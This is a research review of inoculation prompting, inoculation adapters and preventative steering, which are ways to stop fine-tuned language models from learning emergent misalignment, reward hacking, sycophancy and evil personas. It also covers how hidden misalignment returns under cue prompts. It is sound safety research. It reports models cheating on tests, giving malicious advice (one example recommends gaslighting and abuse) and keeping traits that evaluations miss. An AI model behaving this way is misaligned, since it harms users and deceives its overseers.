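Tan and colleagues' simplest experiment closely matches the linear model with two traits. They rewrote the answers to mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish afterwards but still often wrote in capitals. When they included "You always capitalize your responses", it wrote in Spanish with almost no capitals.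 The Spanish prompt also weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, but not in Qwen2.5-7B.

In a second experiment, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half had an inoculation prompt. The model reliably learned to answer in French. This is weaker evidence for absorption, because a model that had learned to use Spanish with the prompt and French without it would give the same result.

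Tan and colleagues repeated the Spanish-and-capitals experiment with Qwen2.5-7B to see how the two traits develop during training. At intervals, they used a neutral prompt and measured the log-probability of ten responses that each showed only one of the traits. A log-probability of 0 means certainty. When they inoculated against Spanish, the log-probability of capitalised English responses rose almost to 0, while that of Spanish responses without capitals soon levelled off. This should happen if the pressure to learn Spanish fades early. However, log-probabilities measure what the model has learned, not the pressure to learn it, and a model that was learning to use Spanish only with the inoculation prompt could produce the same plateau.

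Another experiment tested whether a prompt works because of what the model associates with it. Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers, using one of the two sentences as the inoculation prompt. "You are Bob" now protected against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak it, although the sentence had not worked before the model learned the association. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals. Responses in Spanish without capitals became more likely, but their average log-probability levelled off at about −5, a probability of less than 1%.

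The supplied trait also has to match the data closely. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code that contained a trigger phrase and 6,000 examples of secure code that did not. Telling the model that it was malicious whenever an unusual token appeared greatly reduced the misalignment that the trigger caused. Telling it only that it was malicious helped much less. In terms of the linear model, the simpler prompt supplies malice on every example, but only the half with insecure code requires it.

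Without a trigger, the general prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, reward hacking and answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each data set, perhaps because the prompt supplied the broad trait but not the narrow one.

Wichers and colleagues tested prompts against four unwanted habits: cheating on programming tests, relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and writing abusive replies. In the programming experiment, every solution in the training data was a cheat. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the fine-tuned Qwen model still produced more correct solutions than it had before training. It could presumably still learn code syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating examples.

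If this view is right, prompts that elicit more of a trait before training should protect better against learning it. The correlation between elicitation and protection was 0.57 for both cheating and agreeing with wrong answers, 0.69 for abuse and 0.90 for the misleading cue. These figures include neutral and unrelated prompts, so part of the correlation may reflect only the difference between relevant and irrelevant instructions. Some prompts that elicited a lot of agreement with wrong answers protected poorly against learning that behaviour.

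The cheating figure comes from a second model, Mixtral. In the Qwen model, none of the prompts elicited any cheating before training, yet some still protected it from learning to cheat. Wichers and colleagues point out that Qwen was a base model and so followed instructions poorly. That explains why the prompts elicited no cheating, but not why some of them worked. A prompt may have made cheating solutions more likely, but not likely enough to appear in a sample. Training depends on the probability the model assigns to the response in the data, so a small rise could still reduce the pressure to learn to cheat.

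In preliminary experiments, protection also weakened with longer training on cheating and on abusive replies. The linear model doesn't predict this, because more training only brings w closer to u − a. But a prompt acts through the same weights that training changes, so the value of a can drift as the model's response to the prompt changes. A steering vector adds a fixed amount at its layer, and a frozen adapter keeps its own weights, so both should be more stable.

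### Evidence from inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues compared adapters with prompts, preventative steering and other methods in nine setups, using models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. Each data set combined a wanted trait, such as speaking French or citing academic sources, with an unwanted one, such as flattery, hate speech or emergent misalignment. A method that stopped all learning would therefore have failed.

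In most setups, attaching the inoculation adapter lowered the loss at the start of task training, as the explanation requires. But Grant and colleagues found that steering vectors can protect the model at strengths that raise the loss, so a lower initial loss isn't necessary for protection.

The adapters' clearest advantage was with traits that prompts could not elicit. In one setup, researchers trained a Llama model on French answers written in a cipher that shifts each letter of a word by a different amount, so that "chat" becomes "jpjd". They wanted it to learn French but not the cipher. They couldn't inoculate it with a prompt, because it was unable to use the cipher when asked. With an inoculation adapter that already produced the cipher, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning to encode it, even though the training data contained no unencoded French words. This is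 evidence that an adapter can supply one part of a task and leave the model to learn another, although even the model trained without an adapter used the cipher badly.

The other two setups involved hate speech, which a safety-trained model refused to write, and flattery in a base model that didn't reliably follow instructions. Inoculation prompts performed poorly in all three setups. Preventative steering succeeded in two, and adapters were among the best methods in every setup. In the base model, only adapters suppressed any flattery.

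Averaged over the nine setups, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but preserved less of the wanted ones than prompts or steering did. Riché and colleagues tried to improve this with gates, which learn how strongly to apply the frozen adapter to each token. The gated version preserved about as much of the wanted traits as steering and suppressed the unwanted ones more strongly. In a further version, the gate also turns the task adapter down as it turns the inoculation adapter up:

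total change = g × inoculation adapter + (1 − g) × task adapter

This version preserved about as much of the wanted traits as unprotected training, but its suppression was only about as strong as steering's.

The results varied so much between setups that the confidence intervals are wide and the size of any advantage is uncertain. The comparison favoured the older methods in one respect, because Riché and colleagues chose the best of three prompts or vectors in each of the four emergent misalignment setups but trained only one inoculation adapter per setup.

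Africa and Holmes found a worse trade-off when they tested the basic adapter on three newer models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. The training answers combined reckless sports advice with historical background, which the researchers wanted the models to keep providing. In two of the models, the adapter reduced the misalignment that appeared when a user asked for such advice, but it also removed the historical background.

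Absorption may not be the only reason that adapters work. Riché and colleagues suggest that the task adapter could learn some of the unwanted trait in a form that builds on the inoculation adapter and stops working without it. The trait would then depend on an adapter that users can't restore through a prompt. Inoculation prompts don't have this protection. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained with them can still misbehave under harmless-looking instructions.

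### Whether the model needs to know that misbehaviour is allowed

Another explanation of inoculation prompting is that cheating no longer implies bad character when the prompt describes it as acceptable in the exercise. Without such a prompt, a model that cheats in training might come to act like a character that breaks rules, and then misbehave elsewhere. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation prompts reduced the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90%, even though the model still learned to cheat. The explanation also fits the finding by Betley and colleagues that training on insecure code causes no comparable misalignment when the user openly asks for such code.

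Inoculation adapters are evidence against this as a general explanation. They consist only of weight changes learned from examples of the trait, with no description of the exercise or statement that misbehaviour is allowed. If the model needed an account of its situation, an adapter trained on malicious answers to ordinary questions should not protect it. Some successful prompts don't fit the explanation either. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gives no permission and assigns the model the bad character that, under this explanation, it must avoid.

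Absorption explains all these cases more simply, since a prompt, a vector and an adapter can each supply the trait. Permission may still have an effect when a prompt grants it. Riché and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, where the training responses are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the responses it learns from, so the prompt's description of the situation can also change which behaviour the model tries.

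## The view that the behaviour is tied to the training context

If the absorption view is right, a model trained with an inoculation prompt learns less of the unwanted trait. If the trait has instead become conditionalised, the model has learned it in full but shows it only in response to that prompt or similar ones, so a test without such a prompt won't reveal it.

### Why any fixed prompt can look protective

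If every training example begins with the same sentence, two rules fit the data equally well: "always answer like this" and "answer like this when the sentence is there". The rules agree on every training example, so the loss doesn't favour either. This is true even if the sentence has nothing to do with the trait.

A toy model shows how the learning might divide between the rules. Suppose that a language model shows a trait at the level

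trait = g + (a + c)s

where s is 1 when the prompt is present and 0 when it is absent. The prompt alone elicits a before training. During training the model learns a general part g, which appears everywhere, and a part c that depends on the prompt. If the training data show the trait at level 1, and every example includes the prompt, the squared-error loss is

L = ½(g + a + c − 1)²

The gradient is the same for g and c. If both start at zero, they grow together until each equals (1 − a)/2.

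Now suppose that training rotates among n wordings of the prompt, each with its own c. Every example updates g, but only one example in n updates any particular c. The general part therefore grows n times as fast, and training ends with

g = n(1 − a)/(n + 1)

| Training prompt | Elicited before training (a) | Trait afterwards, without the prompt | Trait afterwards, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
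| Meaningless, one wording | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Meaningless, thousands of wordings | 0 | Almost 1 | 1 |
| Partly eliciting, one wording | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Partly eliciting, thousands of wordings | 0.6 | Almost 0.4 | 1 |
| Fully eliciting | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training with a single meaningless sentence in the prompt halves the score when the model is tested without it, although the model has learned to show the trait in full whenever the sentence is present. Non-specific absorption could produce the same test score, but the model would then have learned less of the trait overall, and putting the sentence back wouldn't bring out the full trait. Both mechanisms operate in the rows for the partly eliciting prompt. The prompt supplies 0.6 of the trait, so the weights don't have to learn that part, and some of what they do learn depends on the prompt.

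The split between g and c is equal because the example is simple. A real network might pick up one sentence as a cue much more readily than another.

### Repeating seven inoculation experiments

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke repeated and extended seven setups from the two original papers on inoculation prompting, using Qwen2.5 models. They compared ordinary inoculation prompts with thousands of rephrasings, and with irrelevant prompts such as a fact about a planet or an invented profession for the assistant.

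In five of the seven setups, at least some irrelevant prompts noticeably suppressed a trait. When a model was trained to be playful and answer in French, irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed some of what it learned. An inoculation prompt aimed at playfulness also suppressed French. Using thousands of rephrasings of that prompt restored most of the French but only a little of the playfulness, much as the toy model predicts for a prompt that elicits most of the unwanted trait.

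Rephrasing usually worked less well. With insecure code and reward hacking, it removed most or all of the protection against emergent misalignment. With Spanish answers in capital letters, it restored the wanted trait but also the unwanted one. In that setup, irrelevant prompts strengthened both traits on new questions instead of weakening them as expected, which a simple conditionalisation account doesn't explain.

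Models trained on insecure code with Qwen's default system prompt showed much less emergent misalignment when tested with another generic system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant". They would have seemed safer than models tested with their training prompt, even though nobody had tried to prevent the misalignment.

Riché and Warncke also note that a prompt can mislead researchers by preventing nearly all learning. If it asks for exactly what the training data contain, the model can already produce the right answers, so the loss can barely fall. The absence of the unwanted trait is then little evidence of selectivity.

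Each of their results comes from a single training run, and one of their setups, which used programming problems, was inconclusive. They couldn't determine how much of inoculation's effect comes from conditionalisation, but they think the method "mainly involves genuine inoculation" when it works well. They also suspect that genuine inoculation is itself a selective kind of conditionalisation. On this view, the model quickly learns to show the unwanted trait in response to the prompt, after which training puts little pressure on it to learn the trait more generally.

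Grant and colleagues found that neutral prompts gave almost no protection, but their models' behaviour also depended partly on context. When they tested the defended models with a different system prompt from the one used in training, the "evil" scores fell from the low thirties to 4.8 for preventative steering and 1.2 for inoculation with rotating prompts. The undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. Much of the "evil" that remained despite the defences was therefore tied to the training context.

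### What brings the behaviour back

If a trait depends on context, restoring part of that context should bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues, in *Conditional misalignment*, found that this happens even when developers haven't added a training prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Models trained on up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the coding data, the rate rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%.

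Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the control by Betley and colleagues in which users openly ask for insecure code. After this training, GPT-4.1 behaved well on the standard questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues added an educational framing like the one in the training data, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers under the same framing. An innocent explanation in the training data may therefore confine misalignment to similar contexts instead of preventing it.

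A wide range of prompts could bring back unwanted behaviour in inoculated models. After GPT-4.1 had learned from insecure code under a prompt describing it as malicious, harmless instructions about honesty or truthfulness could produce misaligned answers. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Another experiment inoculated GPT-4.1 against adopting the persona of a notorious dictator. The persona almost disappeared with no system prompt, but with the training prompt it appeared in nearly 100% of answers, compared with 31% in models trained without inoculation. Prompts with the opposite meaning also brought it back in some models. One harmless prompt had no effect in some training runs but produced the persona in 90% of answers in others. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only prompts closely resembling it brought the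 persona back.

Dubiński and colleagues got better results when they trained GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself. The model learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When they restored the prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training data. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer had any effect on the model trained on its own answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, but neither change removed the problem, and Qwen3-32B did not benefit comparably from training on its own answers.

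Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that a prompt's ability to act as a cue depends on the internal state it creates in the model. They measured Qwen2.5 models' activations just before the first word of an answer and compared them with the average for the inoculated training examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for a measure of similarity between the prompts' texts. For capital letters, the correlation was 0.90 with activations and −0.24 with text. A negated prompt shares its subject and most of its words with the original, so the two may well put the model in similar states, which would help explain why a prompt with the opposite meaning can act as a cue. The evidence is correlational,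 and Kwon and colleagues did not test whether moving the activations towards the training state brings the behaviour back.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also found that a prompt's meaning poorly predicted whether the model would give misaligned answers. The paper used an invented token to mark the training context. Prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, or replaced the token with ordinary English synonyms, often still produced misaligned answers. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

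### Looking inside inoculated models

Test scores without the training prompt can't distinguish a model that lacks a trait from one that isn't showing it. In 2026 an independent researcher tried to do so by measuring activations in Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The researcher trained one model without a prompt, one with a prompt calling the assistant malicious, one with unrelated statements of fact, and one with 2,500 paraphrases of the malicious prompt. On questions outside medicine, asked without a system prompt, the model trained without a prompt gave misaligned answers 37.4% of the time. Training with the malicious prompt reduced this to 3.6%, about the level before fine-tuning. Training with the unrelated facts reduced it to 14.3%, and with the paraphrases to 16.7%.

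The researcher used the difference in mean activations between the unprotected model and the original as a misalignment direction. With no prompt at test time, the protected models had moved less along this direction, by an amount that depended on how well they behaved, regardless of whether their training prompt concerned malice. When the researcher restored the training prompts, all three protected models moved about halfway back towards the unprotected one, measured against a model trained on correct medical advice. Conditionalisation predicts this, whereas non-specific absorption would have left less of the trait to recover. However, training on correct advice also moved a model 61% of the way along the direction, so the direction partly reflects medical fine-tuning in general.

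Without the untrained model as a comparison, a rise in misaligned answers when the training prompt is restored could be mistaken for hidden misalignment coming back. On a set of eight questions, restoring the malicious prompt raised misaligned answers from 0% to 36.8%, but the same prompt produced 39.7% in the untrained model. For the model trained with unrelated facts, restoring its prompt raised the rate from 0.4% to 22.6%, compared with 0.2% in the untrained model. Several new factual statements had a similar effect. At least in this model, training with the malicious prompt did not measurably increase an existing weakness, while training with the harmless-looking prompt created a new one.

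### What conditionalisation leaves unexplained

The models that Tan and colleagues inoculated kept their narrow habits without the training prompt, but lost most of their broad misalignment. If the models had simply tied everything they learned to the prompt, removing it should have removed the narrow habits too.

However, the narrow tests resemble the training data. A coding request may be enough to cue insecure code even without the system prompt, and the inoculated models wrote it less often on programming problems from other collections. Riché and Warncke suggest that conditionalisation may first weaken traits that appear only as a side effect of training, and have less effect on traits present in the training data. If so, a meaningless prompt could suppress broad misalignment and leave the narrow habit mostly intact.

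The model doesn't always keep the narrow behaviour it was taught, either. In the medical experiment, the model trained with the malicious prompt was scored from 0 to 1 for giving the kind of bad advice it had been taught. It scored 0.048 without the prompt and 0.787 with it, while the unprotected model scored 0.765. Some of the rise could come from the prompt itself, which makes even an untrained model misbehave, but the low score without it shows that the model hadn't kept the behaviour for ordinary use.

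A stronger objection is that the meaning of the prompt often matters. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo prompt that closely resembled one of their successful prompts but didn't mention that the code contained errors. Neither the placebo nor a meaningless string protected against emergent misalignment, though both should have worked if any fixed pattern were enough.

In a variant of the "Alice" and "Bob" experiment, the model first learned to speak German as Alice and Spanish as Bob, and was then trained only on German answers. Bob kept speaking Spanish if the second-stage prompt named Alice, but switched to German if the prompt was neutral. Without the first stage, naming Alice did not stop Bob from speaking German, so the effect depended on the learned association. But the first stage also taught the model to treat the two names as different contexts, which would make it easier to tie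 the German to Alice. The result therefore fits selective conditionalisation as well as absorption.

Both mechanisms probably contribute. Some researchers informally guess that each accounts for about half of inoculation's effect on emergent misalignment from insecure code. No experiment has measured the split, and it probably varies with the prompt, the data and the training procedure.

### Making the context matter less

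Ordinary inoculation gives the model no examples of how to behave without the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add some in *Don't Inoculate Everything* with their method, stratified inoculation. It needs a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The researchers pair these with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, and give the inoculation prompt to all the other examples. Clean examples make up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeat them until they make up 25% of the examples used in training.

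In the toy model, these examples add cases where s is 0. They push the general part of the unwanted trait towards 0 and the general part of the wanted trait towards 1. The method thus uses conditionalisation deliberately, to make the unwanted trait depend on the prompt while the wanted trait appears without it.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the method in six setups, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In every setup, when prompts didn't request the unwanted trait, models trained this way showed it less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples just as often with the inoculation prompt attached helped less, so the benefit came partly from the change of context and not only from the extra training. The method depends on reliable sorting, since putting examples of the unwanted trait into the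 clean set made the trait appear more often in ordinary use.

The models could still show the trait when a prompt asked for it. To reduce this effect, the researchers replaced up to half of the examples of the trait under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The trait became less common under that prompt, roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

Consistency training instead repairs a model after inoculation. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected about 200 answers from each of their inoculated Llama and Qwen models without a system prompt. They then trained each model to give the same answers with the inoculation prompt restored.

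Before consistency training, models trained on reckless sports advice gave almost no misaligned answers without the prompt, but gave them between 28.9% and 40.4% of the time with it. One pass of consistency training reduced the rate with the prompt by 96% to 100%. Training on 200 ordinary instructions reduced it only partly, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result. Among 17 other prompts, paraphrases and indirect requests produced misaligned answers in the sports models at most 3% of the time. In models trained on medical or financial advice, the strongest general request for malice still had a noticeable effect.

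Gautam and Shah describe the repair as copying a model's good default behaviour over the trigger that inoculation left behind. The result shows that a little training can weaken the link between the prompt and the behaviour. The trait may still be in the weights, though, because the model may only have learned to respond differently to a wider range of prompts.

A third option is to supply the trait through something that isn't available at test time. Riché and colleagues looked in three setups for unexpected cues that bring the trait back, and found many after inoculation prompting. The trait returned under prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Models trained with the basic inoculation adapter showed no new sensitivity to these prompts, and an automated search found none either. Some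 gated versions did react to them.

### An experiment that separates the accounts

Researchers have to vary the training and test contexts independently to tell the accounts apart. They could train models with no added prompt, a related prompt or an unrelated one, using a single wording in some runs and many in others. They could then test every model with its training prompt, similar prompts and prompts unlike anything in training. Riché and Warncke recommend using different system prompts for the baseline, the intervention and the test, so that the baseline doesn't benefit from a closer match between training and testing.

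The useful quantity is the change that training causes within one context:

learned trait = score after training − score before training, under the same prompt

In the toy model, this is g without the training prompt and g + c with it. The difference between the two is c, the part that depends on the prompt. For a prompt that appears to protect the model, the accounts predict:

| Account | Unwanted trait learned, new context | Unwanted trait learned, training prompt restored | Wanted trait learned, new context |
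|---|---|---|---|
| Trait-specific absorption | Little | Little | Much |
| Non-specific absorption | Little | Little | Little |
| Conditionalisation of every trait | Little | Much | Little |
| Conditionalisation of the unwanted trait only | Little | Much | Much |

The usual test, in the first column, can't distinguish between any of the four. The test in the second column can fail if the prompt alone already produces as much of the trait as the scale or the training data allow, as the malicious prompt did in the medical experiment. In that case, weaker prompts or activation measurements are more informative.

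The choice of wanted trait also affects whether a method looks selective. If the wanted trait is the narrow behaviour shown in the training data and the unwanted trait is a broad side effect, any method that prevents generalisation will seem to suppress only the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues therefore use pairs of traits that both normally generalise to new questions.

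## Does the direction matter? Tests with random vectors and unrelated prompts

A vector or prompt that protects a model during training might work because it represents the unwanted trait, or because any equally strong intervention would interfere with learning. Grant and colleagues tested this for both preventative steering and inoculation prompting by replacing the vector or prompt with an unrelated one and training again. They then altered the gradient to see how much of the protection depends on the trait's direction.

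### The data and the two defences

In their main experiments, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, on 4,681 malicious answers that the model itself had written when told to be evil. In one example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting, isolation and cycles of abuse. These answers directly display the trait the researchers wanted to block, whereas in emergent misalignment the bad behaviour is a side effect of narrower training.

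To measure the trait, they asked each model 20 questions, ten times each, and had GPT-4.1 mini score every answer from 0 to 100 for evil. The original model scored 0. Three passes through the data with no defence raised the score to 91.7. They also had Llama-3.3-70B rescore 192,000 answers. Its scores were typically about 8 points higher, but it didn't significantly reverse any of the 5,005 significant differences between conditions. The ranking of conditions is therefore more reliable than the exact scores.

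For preventative steering, they added twice the "evil" persona vector to the residual stream after the 20th of the model's 28 layers, at every token. For inoculation, they put a prompt before the user's message, picked at random from three for each example. One of the three includes the instruction "Prioritize cruelty in your answers." When tested after training without the defence, the steered model scored 33.3 and the inoculated model scored 31.6. About a third of each model's answers still scored 50 or more.

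### Matching strength with capital letters

A larger multiple of the vector strengthens one defence, and a smaller set of prompts strengthens the other. An earlier version of the study fixed these settings without giving a reason. In the latest version, Grant and colleagues chose them based on how much each defence interferes with a harmless lesson.

The researchers converted all the malicious answers to capital letters, so that a model trained on them would learn both to be evil and to write in capitals. A selective defence should block only the evil. On a separate set of questions, the undefended model wrote 99.4% of its letters as capitals. They chose three prompts, the smallest number that preserved at least half of this habit, and then a steering strength of 2, which came closest to the same result. The table shows how a range of settings performed on the main test questions.

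| Defence during training | "Evil" score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, strength 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Inoculation, 10 prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Inoculation, 5 prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Inoculation, 3 prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Inoculation, 1 prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

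Mild steering (strength 1) removes about a third of the evil and almost none of the capitals. But every setting that nearly eliminates the evil also nearly eliminates the capitals, even though neither the vector nor the prompts have anything to do with letter case. If a defence only supplied the trait and left the rest of the data to be learned, the model should have learned the capitals at any strength. Strong protection must therefore also work in some less specific way.

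### Random vectors and irrelevant prompts

For the main control, Grant and colleagues replaced the "evil" vector with a random vector of the same length, and then with a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They also replaced the "evil" prompts with facts about bananas or the Eiffel Tower, instructions to stay neutral, or requests for sycophancy. Each of these runs used a single prompt throughout, so the fairest comparison is with the single "evil" prompt.

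| Added during training | Share of the undefended "evil" score that remained |
|---|---|
| "Evil" vector | 36% |
| Sycophancy vector | 95% |
| Random vector | 98% |
| One "evil" prompt | 2% |
| Sycophancy prompts | 66% on average |
| Neutral prompts | 95% |
| Random facts | 97% |

The vector results are strong evidence against non-specific absorption, at least at this strength. If absorption were non-specific, a random vector of the same length should have absorbed or disrupted about as much learning as the "evil" vector did, but it had almost no effect. The results also count against the simplest form of conditionalisation, in which a model ties what it learns to any fixed cue. The random vector was present in every training example, and so was each random fact, yet the model showed nearly the full trait once they were removed. Tan and colleagues likewise concluded in *Inoculation Prompting*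 that prompts work only if their meaning suits the trait.

Other experiments, including several by Riché and Warncke and the study of bad medical advice, have found that irrelevant prompts do protect against unwanted traits. The type of trait may explain part of the disagreement. Many of those experiments measured emergent misalignment, a side effect that conditionalisation may weaken first, while Grant and colleagues measured a trait that every training answer displayed.

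### Why sycophancy prompts sometimes worked

The sycophancy prompts are harder to explain. On the data in capital letters, one left 55% of the evil and another left 92%. Perhaps some requests for sycophancy also suggest an assistant with bad character. But the sycophancy vector gave almost no protection, so any such overlap isn't visible along it.

Dependence on context is a better-supported explanation. When Grant and colleagues tested the models with a system prompt not used in training, evil scores fell by 51.1 points for the models trained with sycophancy prompts, but by only 5.3 points for the model trained with the random vector. Most of the evil that remained after training with sycophancy prompts therefore depended on the training context.

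Relevant prompts could also suppress traits they didn't mention. A single prompt asking for capital letters left only 18% of the evil, although it didn't refer to character. With three capitalisation prompts in rotation, 80% remained. Irrelevant facts and neutral instructions always left at least 92%, whatever the training procedure. Grant and colleagues point out that an associative account predicts this pattern if a prompt that accounts for part of what the model would learn from the data also keeps it from learning most of the rest. On that view, the model ignores a fact about bananas because the fact doesn't help predict the answers. An instruction to write in capitals predicts the case of every letter, so it is a useful cue for the whole style of answer.

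How selectively a prompt appears to suppress a trait depends heavily on the training procedure. Grant and colleagues trained the model on its own Spanish answers in capital letters, using the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." This almost eliminated the Spanish, but it also cut capitals from 97% to 3%. They then switched to translated answers and to Tan and colleagues' procedure, which computes the loss only on the response, uses a smaller adapter and makes one pass through the data. The Spanish disappeared and 98% of the letters were still capitals, as in the original study. On the same translated answers, computing the loss only on the response was enough to raise capitals from 35% to 92%.

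The amount of training also matters. In the main experiment, the inoculated model scored 1.2 after a single-pass run and 31.6 after three passes. Anthropic has likewise reported that extra passes sometimes weaken inoculation.

### How the training pressure changes

To see why the "evil" vector works and a random one doesn't, Grant and colleagues measured the direction in which each training example would push the activations:

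C = average over tokens of cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

Here −∂L/∂h is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the activation h at layer 20, and v is the persona vector. C is positive for a push towards the trait and negative for a push away from it.

Before training, the average push towards evil over 200 "evil" examples was 0.0122 with no defence, −0.0214 with steering and 0.0023 with inoculation. Steering reversed the push, and inoculation reduced it almost to zero.

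These numbers are tiny. For comparison, two random vectors with as many dimensions as this model's activations typically have a cosine of about ±0.017. The averages are meaningful only because a small push can add up when it has the same sign across many tokens and training steps.

Training also pushes the model to counteract a random vector, because the model predicts the data better without it. But the data were not pushing the model along that direction, so counteracting the vector did not reverse any harmful change. The data still pushed the model towards evil, as the linear model of absorption predicts.

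The measurements also predicted that the "evil" vector would reduce sycophancy more than the sycophancy vector would reduce evil. At strength 5, the "evil" vector created strong pressure away from both traits, while the sycophancy vector created strong pressure away from sycophancy but almost none away from evil. After training, the "evil" vector had cut sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but the sycophancy vector had cut evil only from 91.7 to 81.4.

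The gradient at an activation only indirectly indicates how training will move it. Grant and colleagues therefore also measured how activations moved after one real training step on each of 100 examples, with the defence removed again. At layer 20, steering made the movement less evil for every example, and inoculation did so for 93%.

The fully trained models differed in the same way. Compared with the original model, the average activation had moved 5.7 units towards evil after undefended training and 2.2 units after inoculation. After steering, it had moved 7.0 units away from evil, so the model had less activity along the "evil" direction than before training.

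### Forcing the gradient to change sign

The gradient measurements are only correlations. To test whether the push along the "evil" direction causes the model to learn the trait, Grant and colleagues changed it during training. Let g be the direction −∂L/∂h for one token, v the persona vector scaled to length one, and s = g · v the part of the push that lies along v. They tried three changes:

Push away: replace g with g − sv − |s|v

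Push towards: replace g with g − sv + |s|v

Remove: replace g with g − sv

For example, if g = (0.3, 0.4) and v = (1, 0), pushing away gives (−0.3, 0.4), pushing towards leaves g unchanged, and removal gives (0, 0.4). The researchers applied the change to every token at all 28 layers during one pass through the data. The table gives the "evil" score after training.

| Defence and direction | Unchanged | Push away | Push towards | Remove |
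|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, "evil" direction | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| None, random direction | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Steering, "evil" direction | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Inoculation, "evil" direction | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Pushing away from evil almost completely prevented the model from learning the trait, while pushing along a random direction had no such effect. This is the study's best evidence that the direction matters. General damage to the model doesn't explain this effect, because the model's answers remained mostly coherent, scoring 81.8 for coherence compared with 89.4 after ordinary training.

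The opposite intervention could create the trait. When Grant and colleagues trained the model on harmless answers but forced the push to point towards evil, its evil score rose from 0 to 97.7, though coherence fell to 47.5. Steering kept the highest score to 1.0, while it reached 73.6 with inoculation.

The manipulation is much cruder than steering, though, because it forces the same sign on every token at every layer throughout training. Under ordinary steering, the pressure away from evil weakened during training from −0.0226 to −0.0040 as the weights adjusted to the vector. The experiment shows what a push in each direction can do, but it doesn't reproduce how steering works over a whole training run.

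### Why removing the push changes so little

The last column of the table shows that removing the gradient's push along the persona vector made almost no difference to how evil the model became, with a score of 89.6 instead of 90.0. This is hard to reconcile with a simple directional account, in which the model learns to be evil because the gradient pushes its activations along that vector, so removing the push should slow the learning. Removing it during steering weakened the defence, but the score of 43.2 was still less than half the undefended score. About 70% of steering's protection therefore remained without any push along the vector.

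An invented example shows how reversing a push can block a trait even when removing the push doesn't. Suppose the strength of the trait is the sum of two activations, h₁ + h₂. Both start at 0, and the target total is 2. With a squared-error loss, training pushes each activation up in proportion to the remaining error, e = 2 − h₁ − h₂. Suppose also that the persona vector covers only h₁.

Ordinary training: the push is (e, e), and the trait reaches 2

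Push along h₁ removed: the push is (0, e), and the trait still reaches 2

Push along h₁ reversed: the push is (−e, e), and the trait stays at 0

With the push removed, all of the trait's growth comes from h₂. With the push reversed, every increase in h₂ comes with an equal decrease in h₁, so the trait can't grow, the error never shrinks, and h₁ keeps falling. Something similar happened when Grant and colleagues pushed the real model away from evil for three passes instead of one. Its average position along the "evil" direction went from −22.8 to −859.8, and its answers became gibberish.

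The example also suggests why steering still protects the model when the push along the vector is gone. Adding 2 to h₁ during training eliminates the error, so training doesn't change h₂.

The reversal along the persona vector matters for the trait, but it is a small part of how steering changes the gradient. When Grant and colleagues subtracted the undefended gradients from the steered ones, 65.2% of the squared difference lay along a single direction, but that direction had a cosine of only 0.254 with the persona vector. At most about 8% of the squared difference lay along the persona vector itself.

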